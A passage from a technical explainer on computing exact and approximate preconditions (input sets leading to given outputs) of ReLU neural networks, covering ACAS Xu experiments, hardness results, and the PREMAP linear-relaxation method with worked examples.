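The ACAS Xu networks, designed for unmanned aircraft, replace a lookup table of over 2 GB (*Reluplex*, 2017). There are 45 of these networks (*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2021). Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, although Sotoudeh and Thakur report five layers. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both.

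In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur let the other aircraft's position vary over a plane for each of eight fixed combinations of heading and speeds. They used a server limited to 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. For comparison, they also ran their own method, DPPre, which uses approximate bounds and improves as the user divides the plane into smaller squares.

| Slice | Linear regions | Exact method (s) | DPPre, 25 × 25 (s) | DPPre, 55 × 55 (s) | DPPre, 100 × 100 (s) |
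|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, slow | 33,200 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 43.2 | 141.3 |
| Head-on, fast | 30,769 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 39.0 | 128.0 |
| Perpendicular, slow | 37,251 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 141.7 |
| Perpendicular, fast | 33,931 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 39.2 | 127.5 |
| Opposite, slow | 36,743 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 46.7 | 152.5 |
| Opposite, fast | 38,965 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 45.2 | 147.3 |
| Perpendicular from the other side, slow | 36,037 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 146.4 |
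| Perpendicular from the other side, fast | 33,208 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 39.5 | 130.2 |

The exact method processed about 3,000 regions per second in every slice, so its running time depended almost entirely on the number of regions. DPPre was slightly faster with 25 × 25 squares but left most of the interesting part of the plane undecided. With 100 × 100 squares, it took more than ten times as long as the exact method, and its boundaries were still imprecise. The exact plots also showed some suspicious recommendations.

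The comparison is a little unfair to DeepPoly, the tool that supplies DPPre's bounds. As Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, its designers meant it for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many dimensions, whereas this experiment used it to map a large two-dimensional region in detail. The exact method's advantage may not hold when many inputs vary slightly.

### What is wrong with DPPre

For each output yi, DeepPoly computes two affine functions that lie below and above it throughout X. These functions form the vectors of lower and upper bounds, L(x) and U(x). DPPre returns every input x for which both L(x) and U(x) lie in Y. Sotoudeh and Thakur claim that this set is a valid precondition "as long as the set Y is convex".

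The claim is false. Let Y be the convex set {y1 ≥ y2}, and suppose that at some input x the lower bounds L(x) are (0, 0) and the upper bounds U(x) are (1, 1). Both points lie in Y, but the bounds also allow the output (0, 1), which does not. Convexity guarantees only that Y contains the line segment from L(x) to U(x), while the bounds allow the output to be anywhere in the box that has these two points as opposite corners.

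This happens in our small network. For a unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the output is at least 0 and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Applying these standard bounds to the three units over the whole square gives

0 ≤ y1 ≤ 0.125x1 + 0.875x2 + 1.75 and −0.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≤ y2 ≤ 1.

The lower bounds lie in Y when 0 ≥ −0.5x1 − 0.5x2, that is, when x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The upper bounds then lie in Y as well, so DPPre's rule returns half the square. This half includes (0, 0), where the bounds are (0, 0) and (1.75, 1) but the actual scores are (0, 1), so class 2 wins. Class 2 wins on an area of 11/32 within the returned set, about 17% of it.

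The rule works if Y is a box, such as the requirement that one score stay below 1500. For y1 ≥ y2, a safe test must compare the lower bound on y1 with the upper bound on y2. Here those bounds are 0 and 1, so they can't prove that y1 ≥ y2 until we divide the square.

The rule fails for output regions like those in the ACAS Xu experiment, which require one score to beat four others. If the program followed the published rule, some of the areas DPPre coloured in may be wrong. Smaller squares tighten the bounds and so reduce the error. Correcting the rule would probably change the running times little, since the program would still have to compute the same bounds for every square.

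The SyReNN paper repeats the timings but leaves out the argument from convexity. In it, Sotoudeh and Thakur write only that DeepPoly over-approximates the possible outputs, so it cannot establish the network's decision for some inputs. That description is correct. If a set certain to contain the output lies entirely within Y, then the output does too.

### Why many inputs make the problem hard

With no limit on the number of inputs, even deciding whether the weakest precondition is empty is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for problems this hard. A proposed solution here specifies which neurons are on, and we can check it efficiently by using linear programming to test whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution.

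We can show that the problem is hard by turning logical formulas into networks. Satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes every clause of a formula true. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables, and it is true when at least one of them is true. The construction below adapts one from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025).

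Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For every clause, subtract a penalty from the network's output. For "x1 or not x2" the penalty is

max(0, 1 − x1 − (1 − x2)),

and other clauses follow the same pattern. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Intermediate values could cheat, however. The four clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2" cannot all be true, but at (0.5, 0.5) none of them incurs a penalty. We therefore also subtract, for each input, its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which a ReLU network can compute as x − max(0, 2x − 1).

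The output is now 0 exactly when the inputs are a solution of the formula, and negative otherwise. If Y is {y ≥ 0}, the weakest precondition is the set of solutions, so a fast test for whether it is empty would solve the satisfiability problem. This construction needs only one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues cite a related theorem by Froese and colleagues, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no added constants ever gives a positive output.

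Measuring the set is harder still. Before computing the penalties, pass each input through the function

s(x) = max(0, 3x − 1) − max(0, 3x − 2),

which is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Every solution of the formula then becomes a cube with sides of length 1/3. If there are k solutions, the volume of the weakest precondition is k/3^n, so anyone who could compute the volume could count the solutions. Counting them is #P-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe the exact computation of preimages as #P-hard too, citing a 2023 proof by Marzari and others.

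These constructions need one input for each variable of the formula, so fixing most of the inputs makes the problem much easier. With only two inputs left free and a fixed number of layers, the bound on the number of regions grows polynomially with layer width, and we can go through every region.

### Why many layers can make the answer long

Even with a single input, the answer can be too long to write down. Consider the function

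t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. It needs only two ReLU units. Applying it twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and L times gives 2^(L − 1). The inputs with an output of at least 0.5 form one separate interval around each peak. With 30 layers, or 60 units, there are 2^29 intervals, more than 500 million. No method can describe this set as a union of fewer convex pieces, whichever direction it works in.

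For larger numbers of inputs, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, quote a bound from earlier work. For n0 inputs and L hidden layers of n1, …, nL units, some choice of weights produces at least

⌊n1/n0⌋ × … × ⌊n(L−1)/n0⌋ × (C(nL, 0) + C(nL, 1) + … + C(nL, n0))

linear regions. Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With one hidden layer there are no factors before the sum, and for our small network the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the number we found. Each further layer multiplies the bound, so the growth is exponential in the depth.

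For two inputs and six layers of 50 units, the shape of the network in an ACAS Xu slice, the formula gives 25^5 × 1,276, or about 12 billion. The slices in the experiment had fewer than 40,000 regions. Such a gap seems normal. Fan and colleagues describe it as known that deep ReLU networks have far fewer regions than they could, both before and during training. They add that the regions are simple in shape. A region could have as many faces as the network has neurons, but most of theirs had far fewer. This explains why exact methods can work on networks whose worst case is intractable, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on a particular network.

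The results of Stargalla and colleagues suggest that there is no general shortcut for finding out in advance how long the list will be. They distinguish six definitions of a linear region, which can give different counts for the same network. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, has two regions if we count combinations of active neurons, as Extend does, and one if we count the affine pieces of the resulting function. They prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer.

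For the four definitions that depend only on the function, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region. A network may therefore have a long list even though it computes a single affine function, and there is no efficient general way to detect this. If a widely believed conjecture about the satisfiability problem is true, no algorithm can decide the question in time 2^o(n) for n inputs, which would be substantially faster than exponential. With more layers, even approximating the number of regions is hard.

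### Smooth functions

The symbolic representation exists only for networks made of piecewise-affine functions. Besides ReLU layers, these include convolutions, which are a restricted kind of affine map, and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each group. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that some smooth functions have no such representation on any domain larger than a point. For example, x² curves everywhere, so no finite list of affine pieces can match it on an interval. Other curved functions do have a representation on a restricted domain. For example, sin² x1 + cos² x2 equals 1 wherever x1 = x2.

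The weakest precondition of a smooth network can have flat sides. For example, a single sigmoid neuron outputs at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least 0, which is a linear condition. But the set where two sigmoids add up to at least 1.2 has a curved boundary, so no finite union of polytopes matches it.

One way round this is to change the network, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with three controllers that used tanh, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. They replaced tanh with min(max(x, −1), 1), which consists of three straight pieces, and then computed exactly which states the controllers could reach. For the controller of an upright pendulum, they found a starting state that led to an unsafe state at the 51st time step. This result is exact for the altered controller, but to apply it to the original, one would have to run the original from the same starting state or bound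 the difference between the two controllers.

### What sizes are within reach

The size of network that exact methods can handle depends mainly on how many dimensions the input varies in. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine, which works along a line, often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The later SyReNN tool was tested on three convolutional image networks. It took 20.8 seconds to process 100 lines for the smallest network and 615.5 seconds for the largest, or about 0.2 and 6 seconds per line. Most units did not change sign along the line, which kept the number of pieces small. In two dimensions, exact methods can handle 300 units, as in the ACAS Xu slices.

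With three varying inputs, the published examples are much smaller. Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, constructed exact preimages to check that such networks decide as intended. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reuses their set-up for VCAS, another collision-avoidance system, which consists of nine networks with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. One of the four inputs is fixed. The exact preimage of one of the nine recommendations took 131 polytopes on average, far fewer than the 1,562 regions into which 21 planes can at most divide a three-dimensional space. Even so, an approximate method that needed 12 polytopes was 564 times faster on average and took less than 20 seconds for every network. *PREMAP* uses a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons to sort points into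 four parking lots, a size chosen so that the exact preimage could be computed for comparison.

For the full five-dimensional input of ACAS Xu, one can examine the linear regions one at a time, moving from each to its neighbours. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports such a search for violations of ten desired properties. For two of the properties, the first region examined exposed every violating network. For another, the search found most of the violations within 10,000 regions. Computing the weakest precondition, however, requires examining every region that might contain part of it, while a single bad region is enough to refute a property.

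Researchers keep improving the algorithms that list or count regions, and Stargalla and colleagues cite more than a dozen, some from 2026. Faster programs can make exact enumeration feasible for more networks, but the hardness results apply to all of these programs. Marzari and colleagues still regard exact enumeration as computationally prohibitive, and their own method gives up certainty to handle larger problems.

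## How does it differ from an under-approximating precondition?

An under-approximating precondition may leave out some inputs that the network maps into the output region Y, whereas the weakest precondition contains all of them. Any input in either set produces an output in Y. An input outside the weakest precondition never does, but one outside an under-approximation might. An over-approximation contains every input that leads to Y and possibly others, so it can only be used to show that an input does not lead to Y. Computing the weakest precondition exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers usually work with one of the two approximations.

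### What follows from each set

An under-approximation is a sufficient condition for the output, an over-approximation is a necessary one, and the weakest precondition is both. In *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call any subset of the exact set a "sufficient precondition" and try to find one that is as weak as possible.

| Question | Under-approximation | Weakest precondition | Over-approximation |
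|---|---|---|---|
| x is in the set. Is f(x) in Y? | yes | yes | unknown |
| x is in X but not in the set. Is f(x) in Y? | unknown | no | no |
| Is Y ever produced? | yes if the set is non-empty, otherwise unknown | yes exactly when the set is non-empty | no if the set is empty, otherwise unknown |
| What share of X leads to Y? | at least the set's share | the set's share | at most the set's share |

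If we know the weakest precondition, asking whether an input is certain to give Y is the same as asking whether it could give Y, because the network returns one output for each input. With an approximation, we have to treat these as separate questions. An input inside an under-approximation is certain to give Y, and an input outside an over-approximation cannot give Y.

The sets are useful for statements about many inputs at once; for a single known input, it is simpler to run the network. *PREMAP*, for example, considers claims that the network maps at least a proportion p of a region into Y, such as that the parking network labels at least 90% of the first lot's square as lot 1. An under-approximation can prove such a claim, because the true share is at least as large as the set's share. An over-approximation can't prove it, because some of its volume may lie outside the true set, but it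 does give an upper limit on the true share, which can refute "at least p" or prove "at most p". Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that over-approximation makes this kind of quantitative analysis impossible.

These are all shares of volume. If the network's inputs in use aren't spread evenly over X, we can't tell from them how often it will produce Y.

### The three sets in the small network

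In our small network, class 1 wins or ties on an area of 49/24, out of 4 for the whole square. This happens when h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 ≥ 1. If x1 ≥ 1/2, then h2 is at least 1/2 and the condition holds whatever x2 is, so the box x1 ≥ 1/2 is an under-approximation. By the same argument with h3, so is the box x2 ≥ 1/2. A union of under-approximations is also an under-approximation, so we can combine the two boxes. They overlap in a square of area 1/4, which we must count only once when computing their combined area.

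The simplest convex over-approximation is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the weakest precondition. Here it is the square minus a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 1/6). The smallest box around the weakest precondition is the whole square, because the weakest precondition contains the opposite corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Set | Type | Area | Area divided by 49/24 |
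|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | under-approximation | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ 1/2 | under-approximation | 1 | 24/49, about 0.49 |
| x1 ≥ 1/2 or x2 ≥ 1/2 | under-approximation | 7/4 | 6/7, about 0.86 |
| WPre(Y) | exact | 49/24 | 1 |
| Convex hull | over-approximation | 25/8 | 75/49, about 1.53 |
| Smallest enclosing box | over-approximation | 4 | 96/49, about 1.96 |

Suppose a sensor reports that x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the sensor for x2 has failed. Every input consistent with this reading lies in the first box, so the decision is certain to be class 1. If instead we know only that both inputs are below −0.5, every possible input lies outside the hull, so the decision is certain to be class 2.

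The two boxes together show that class 1 wins or ties on at least 44% of the square, and the hull shows that it does so on at most 78%. These bounds prove the claim "at least 40%" and refute "at least 80%". The exact figure is 51%, so the claim "at least half" is true, but neither approximation can prove it.

### Measuring how tight an approximation is

The empty set is always a valid under-approximation, and the whole domain is always a valid over-approximation. Beckmann and Setzer (2025) make the same point about programs, where "false" is a sufficient condition for any result and "true" is a necessary one. We can write down both sets without looking at the network, so proving that an approximation is valid does not show that it is useful. We also need to know how close it is to the exact set.

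The usual measure is coverage, the volume of the under-approximation divided by the volume of the weakest precondition. *PREMAP* uses the same ratio for over-approximations, where it is at least 1. For the first parking lot, *PREMAP* reports 0.957 for the under-approximation and 1.092 for the over-approximation, each with four polytopes.

The volume of the exact set is usually unknown. *PREMAP* and Liu and colleagues estimate it by running the network on random inputs and counting how many outputs fall in Y. The coverage is therefore a statistical estimate, even though the guarantee for each member of the set is proved. Sampling is unnecessary if we have both an under-approximation and an over-approximation and can compute their volumes, because the coverage is at least the inner volume divided by the outer one. In the small network, the two boxes and the hull give a proved coverage of at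 least 14/25, or 0.56. The true value is 0.86, and a tighter outer set would raise the bound towards it.

An over-approximation can meet its target even if it rules out no inputs and is therefore useless. In one of *PREMAP*'s tests, the domain was every version of a handwritten-digit image in which the pixels of a central 10 × 10 patch could take any values. The output region was the correct class, and the target for the over-approximation was a ratio of at most 1.25. The whole domain already met this target, which means that the network classified an estimated 80% or more of it correctly. *PREMAP* therefore uses a stricter target of 1.1 for this patch.

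Coverage can also make a good approximation look poor when the network has many inputs. These images have 784 pixels. If the exact set were a box and we approximated it by a box 1% narrower in every dimension, the coverage would be 0.99^784, or about 0.04%.

Liu and colleagues also report the average side length of their boxes, which does not require the exact volume. This measures how much room there is around an input, but it may not rise when the set as a whole improves. In the small network, both boxes have sides of 0.5 and 2, so the average stays at 1.25 when the second box is added, even though coverage rises from 0.49 to 0.86.

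Neither measure depends on where the missing inputs are. If the inputs the network receives in use cluster around (0.3, 0.3), where its output is class 1, the two boxes contain none of them despite covering six sevenths of the set.

### Over-approximating the outputs under-approximates the inputs

Many tools for analysing networks over-approximate the outputs, meaning that they compute a set that is certain to contain them. If we keep only the inputs for which such a tool proves that the output lies in Y, we get an under-approximation of the weakest precondition.

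On the earlier box x1 ≥ 1/2, h1 is 0, h2 is between 0.5 and 1, and h3 is between 0 and 1. Bounding each score separately puts y1 between 0.5 and 2 and y2 between −1 and 0.5. These bounds form a rectangle much larger than the set of actual outputs, which is only a line segment because y2 = 1 − y1 here. But y1 ≥ y2 throughout the rectangle, so the box is a precondition.

If we apply the same calculation to the whole square, y1 lies between 0 and 3.5 and y2 between −1 and 1. Some output pairs within these bounds are in Y and others are not, so we can't accept the square. In general, we can accept fewer inputs when the bounds on the outputs are looser.

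The same bounds also give an over-approximation if we use them differently. Let B(x) be a set that is certain to contain f(x). Then

{x in X : B(x) lies inside Y} ⊆ WPre(Y) ⊆ {x in X : B(x) overlaps Y}.

We include a piece of the input square in the under-approximation if every output that the bounds allow is in Y, and in the over-approximation if at least one is. If we process the whole square as a single piece, the under-approximation is empty and the over-approximation is the whole square, so neither is useful. Cutting the square at x1 = 1/2 makes the under-approximation equal to the box on the right.

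### Complements turn one kind into the other

The complement of an under-approximation of one decision is an over-approximation of the alternatives. It contains all the inputs for which another class wins, plus the inputs of the original class that the under-approximation left out. It is therefore also a mistake to treat every input in the complement as belonging to the alternatives.

In the small network, removing the two boxes leaves the square where both inputs are below 1/2, with an area of 9/4. It contains the whole class 2 pentagon, whose area is 47/24, but also inputs such as (0.3, 0.3), where class 1 wins. The complement of the hull is a triangle on which class 2 always wins, so it under-approximates class 2's region. The ratios change when we take complements. The hull is 1.53 times as large as class 1's region, while the triangle covers only 45% of class 2's.

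Beckmann and Setzer prove the corresponding rule for programs. P is necessary for the result Q exactly when "not P" is sufficient for "not Q", because both statements mean that no run starts outside P and ends in Q.

*PREMAP* uses complements to compare its results with those of Invprop, a method by Kotha and colleagues that originally produced only over-approximations. For the first parking lot, it over-approximates the inputs on which each of the other three lots beats lot 1, then removes them from the domain. The remaining inputs form an under-approximation of lot 1's region, with an estimated coverage of 0.92. This result is the complement of a union of polytopes, which makes it less convenient to inspect piece by piece than a list of polytopes.

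### When the two conditions coincide

We can enlarge an under-approximation or shrink an over-approximation only so far before it stops being valid. As noted earlier, the two limits are the same for a deterministic program that always halts. Beckmann and Setzer's descriptions of them, for a program C and a result Q, show why:

- The weakest sufficient condition holds in a starting state if *every* final state that C can reach from it satisfies Q.
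- The strongest necessary condition holds in a starting state if *at least one* final state that C can reach from it satisfies Q.

If C is deterministic and always halts, each starting state leads to exactly one final state, so "every" and "at least one" mean the same. If C runs forever from some state, the first condition holds there because no final state violates it, while the second fails. For a deterministic program, the strongest necessary condition is therefore the weakest sufficient condition restricted to the states from which the program halts.

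A trained network always halts with a single output, so any gap between an inner and an outer approximation of its weakest precondition comes from the approximation method. For a ReLU network on a bounded polytope and an output region with flat sides, enough computation could close the gap completely.

This would not be true of a network with random behaviour. Suppose we add a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to y1 each time we run the small network. Class 1 is then certain to win or tie only if y1 − y2 was at least 0.1 before the addition, but it can win or tie whenever y1 − y2 was at least −0.1. At the input (0.26, 0.26) the difference is 0.04, so class 1 may win on one run and lose on the next. This input satisfies the strongest necessary condition but not the weakest sufficient one, even if we compute both conditions exactly.

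"Under-approximation" also has a different meaning in incorrectness logic, a method for proving that programs have bugs. Beckmann and Setzer contrast their own method with it. In incorrectness logic, a statement about P and Q means that every final state in Q can be reached from some starting state in P. For the small network, this is true if P is the whole square and Q contains only the output (0, 1), because the input (0, 0) produces it. Most inputs in the square produce something else, so an input in P isn't guaranteed to produce (0, 1).

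### Misreading an approximation

If we read an under-approximation as complete, we will blame the network for failures that may not exist. In another of *PREMAP*'s image tests, the pixels of an 8 × 7 patch in the corner could take any values. By its iteration limit, the best version of the method had found 954 polytopes on which the network was certain to be correct. Their coverage was 0.214, so about 79% of the correctly classified inputs lay outside them. Anyone who assumed that every input outside the polytopes was misclassified would have been wrong about all of these inputs.

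A reported coverage of 100% does not quite prove that a network is correct throughout the domain either. In a test where every pixel could change by up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine within its time limit whether the network was correct throughout the domain. *PREMAP* produced two polytopes that covered 100% of it, "up to sampling error". Even if 10,000 random inputs all fall inside the polytopes, up to about 0.03% of the domain could still lie outside them at the 95% confidence level, and the network could misclassify an image there. One could use linear programming to check whether the two polytopes fill the domain.

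The opposite mistake is to read an over-approximation as a guarantee. If its volume is r times that of the exact set, a fraction 1 − 1/r of it consists of inputs that do not lead to Y. At *PREMAP*'s usual target ratio of 1.25 for controllers, these inputs make up as much as a fifth of the set. They make up 35% of the hull in the small network, including the input (0, 0), where class 2 wins by one point.

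A method's name may not show which kind of set it produces. Beckmann and Setzer use "preconditions" for necessary conditions too, and Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the polytopes that Breutel, Maire and Hayward extracted as over-approximations of the weakest precondition. An input in such a polytope is not guaranteed to produce the given output. The same is true of the over-approximation that Dathathri and colleagues used to balance a pole, which may contain inputs that do not lead to "push left".

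## How are guaranteed approximations computed?

Most current methods bound each ReLU with one straight line below its graph and one above. Combining these lines through all the layers gives one affine function that lies below the network's output and another that lies above it. The lower function yields an under-approximation of the weakest precondition, and the upper one yields an over-approximation. A single pair of bounds is usually too loose on a large domain, so the methods divide the domain and bound each part again. They can stop dividing at any time without losing the guarantee, but good coverage may require hundreds of parts.

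### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u for all network inputs in some region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is off and its output is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its output h = max(z, 0) satisfies

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every slope α between 0 and 1. This replacement of a curve or a kink by two lines is a linear relaxation. The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so it is exact at both ends, which no lower line can be. The lower line passes through the origin, and we can choose its slope. With α = 0 it matches the ReLU wherever the neuron is off, and with α = 1 wherever the neuron is on. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid also have lines below and above them, so unlike the exact methods, this one isn't restricted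 to piecewise-affine networks.

### Back through the layers

Write each inequality that defines the output region Y as g(x) ≥ 0. For the region y1 ≥ y2, g is y1 − y2, and a class with K rivals gives K such functions. Each g is an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, replace every output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and every output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, because a larger output then makes g smaller. For g = 3h1 − 2h2, for example, the lower bound is

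3α1z1 − 2u2(z2 − l2)/(u2 − l2).

The z's are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so we can substitute those functions for them and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound. The exact backward method can double the number of polyhedra at each neuron, whereas this one keeps a single affine function per inequality.

We compute the ranges l and u by the same procedure, starting with the first hidden layer. We treat each neuron's input as if it were the network's output and find the smallest and largest values of its affine bounds on the box of inputs. *PREMAP* uses existing software for these steps, which implements a family of algorithms called LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) and runs on graphics processors.

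Let L and U be the resulting lower and upper bounds on g. If L(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ 0, so x satisfies the inequality. The inputs in X at which the lower bounds for all the inequalities are nonnegative therefore form a polytope inside WPre(Y). If x is in WPre(Y), then U(x) ≥ g(x) ≥ 0 for every inequality, so the polytope of inputs in X at which all the upper bounds are nonnegative contains WPre(Y).

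### One bound for the whole square

For class 1 in our small network, g = h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 − 1. Over the square, the inputs to the three units range from −2.5 to 1.5, from −1 to 1, and from −1 to 1, so all three units are unstable. The coefficients are positive, and the lower bound is

g ≥ α1(x2 − x1 − 0.5) + 2α2x1 + 2α3x2 − 1.

| Slopes (α1, α2, α3) | Inputs certified as class 1 | Area | Coverage |
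|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none, since −1 ≥ 0 is false | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 1 | 24/49 |
| (1, 1, 1) | x1 + 3x2 ≥ 1.5 | 1 | 24/49 |
| (0, 1, 1) | x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2 | 9/8 | 27/49 |

No other slopes certify a larger area than those in the last row. The upper bound, g ≤ (5x1 + 11x2 + 14)/8, has no adjustable slope here and gives the over-approximation 5x1 + 11x2 ≥ −14. This removes only a triangle of area 2/55 at the corner (−1, −1) and leaves a set 1.94 times as large as the true one.

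### Choosing slopes for volume

Verifiers that check whether a property holds throughout a region choose slopes that maximize the minimum of L there, since a positive minimum proves the property. In the small network, the minimum of g is −1. Slopes of zero give L the same minimum, so they are the best choice for such a verifier, but they certify no inputs. With slopes (0, 1, 1), L falls to −5 in one corner but certifies more than half of the true set.

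*PREMAP* therefore chooses the slopes that maximise the polytope's volume. This objective was already in the method's first version, by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. Exact volumes are expensive to compute, so the program samples N points of a region C and counts how many lie in the polytope. The count jumps as points enter or leave, which makes it unsuitable for gradient methods. The program maximises a smooth substitute instead:

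(vol(C)/N) × Σ_j σ(−log(e^(−L1(x_j)) + … + e^(−LK(x_j)))).

The expression inside σ approximates the smallest of the K lower bounds at the sample x_j. The sigmoid σ turns it into a number near 1 if the bounds are all well above zero and near 0 if at least one is well below. After each gradient step, the program moves any slope outside the interval [0, 1] back into it. For an over-approximation, it minimises the same expression with upper bounds instead of lower bounds. Since every slope in the interval gives a valid bound, unrepresentative samples can reduce the coverage but can't make the result wrong.

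### Dividing the domain

Even the best slopes leave a gap, and *PREMAP* narrows it by dividing the domain:

1. Compute a polytope for the whole domain.
2. Choose the part of the domain where the estimated difference in volume between the polytope and the exact set is largest.
3. Divide this part in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the points where some neuron is on from those where it is off.
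4. Recompute the neurons' ranges on both halves, optimise the slopes, and replace the old polytope with the two new ones.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the estimated coverage has reached its target or the iterations have run out.

Smaller parts give narrower ranges, so some neurons become stable and the upper lines of the others move closer to the ReLU. *PREMAP* includes a proof that the under-approximation's volume never decreases between iterations, if we disregard randomness in the optimisation. The parts don't overlap, so we can add the polytopes' volumes without counting anything twice.

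To choose which input's range to halve, the program tries each one and compares the results. In the small network, halving the range of x1 certifies an area of 5/3, which is 40/49 of the true set. Halving the range of x2 certifies 3/2, or 36/49, so x1 is the better choice.

On the left half, where x1 ≤ 0, unit 2 is off. Setting the other two slopes to 1 gives 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5, which is exactly the class 1 region there. On the right half, unit 2 is on, and the bound x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2 certifies an area of 1 out of the class 1 region's 11/8. Only the right half still has a gap, so it is split next. Splitting it at x2 = 0 makes the approximation cover the whole class 1 region.

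| Part | Units still unstable | Inputs certified | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1 and 3 | 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 | 2/3 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2 | 7/8 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | none | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 1/2 |

The areas add up to 49/24, the exact value. Although the network has seven linear regions, three polytopes are enough because a lower line can be exact on all the inputs that matter even if the neuron is unstable. In most networks the approximation does not become exact in a reasonable time, and the program stops at a target such as 75% or 90%.

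With many inputs, the under-approximation is often empty at first and stays empty after any single cut, so comparing volumes gives every input a score of zero. *PREMAP* instead uses sigmoids to measure how close the sampled points are to being certified. On three control networks, this reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% and the running time by 51.0% on average, compared with the volume rule of the 2023 version.

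### Splitting on neurons

Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2^784 parts. For such inputs, *PREMAP* splits on an unstable neuron, which removes that neuron's relaxation error on both sides of the split. It picks the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. In the small network, the square has area 4. Unit 1 is on over an area of only 9/8, but units 2 and 3 each divide the square in half. Splitting on unit 2 is the same as the cut at x1 = 0.

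When a network has few inputs, splitting on inputs usually produces far fewer polytopes than splitting on neurons, because one cut can stabilise several neurons at once. On a small domain for Cartpole, a network that balances a pole on a cart, input splits reached the target with 3 polytopes, while neuron splits needed 106. For a lunar-lander controller, input splits needed 36 polytopes and neuron splits 134, but neuron splits were faster, taking 14 seconds instead of 35, because they avoid trying a split on every input.

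Neuron splits in deeper layers raise a difficulty that the paper doesn't fully resolve. The boundary where such a neuron switches on is bent, so it can't be the side of a polytope. According to *PREMAP*, any affine function between the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input can serve as the dividing plane. This does make the polytopes disjoint, but it can break the guarantee. Take a single input x between −1 and 1, and let

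z = max(x, 0) − 0.25 and g = 0.1 − max(z, 0).

The exact set is x ≤ 0.35. A relaxation with slope 1/2 gives the lower bound z ≥ 0.5x − 0.25, which puts the dividing point at x = 0.5. Below that point, the rule treats the neuron as off, which gives g = 0.1, so it certifies every x up to 0.5. But at x = 0.5 the neuron is on and g = −0.15, so the rule certifies inputs outside the exact set.

One can repair an under-approximation by using the "off" polytope only where the upper bound on z is at most 0, and the "on" polytope only where the lower bound is at least 0. This leaves the strip between them uncertified. Another remedy is to run the network on an input to check which side of the split it lies on. This keeps the guarantee, but the parts are no longer polytopes. If the program follows the published rule, some of its polytopes for image networks may contain inputs outside the weakest precondition.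 Splits on inputs or first-layer neurons don't have this problem, because their boundaries are flat.

A neuron split also adds information that can tighten the bounds. On the side where z ≤ 0, we may add βz to a lower bound on g for any β ≥ 0, because βz is never positive there. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that brings a constraint into a formula. Suppose the backward pass has reached g ≥ −z, and we have only a loose upper bound U(x) on z. Without the multiplier, we can conclude only that g ≥ −U(x). With β = 1, βz cancels −z, so g ≥ 0 on the whole side. On the side where z ≥ 0, we subtract βz instead.

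*PREMAP* optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. The multipliers can help only if the bounds on z are loose. In the small network, each z is an exact affine function of the inputs, so the best β is zero. In the experiments with over-approximations, the optimised multipliers were also almost always close to zero. The paper tentatively attributes this to a nearly flat objective there.

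### Feeding the output back into the bounds

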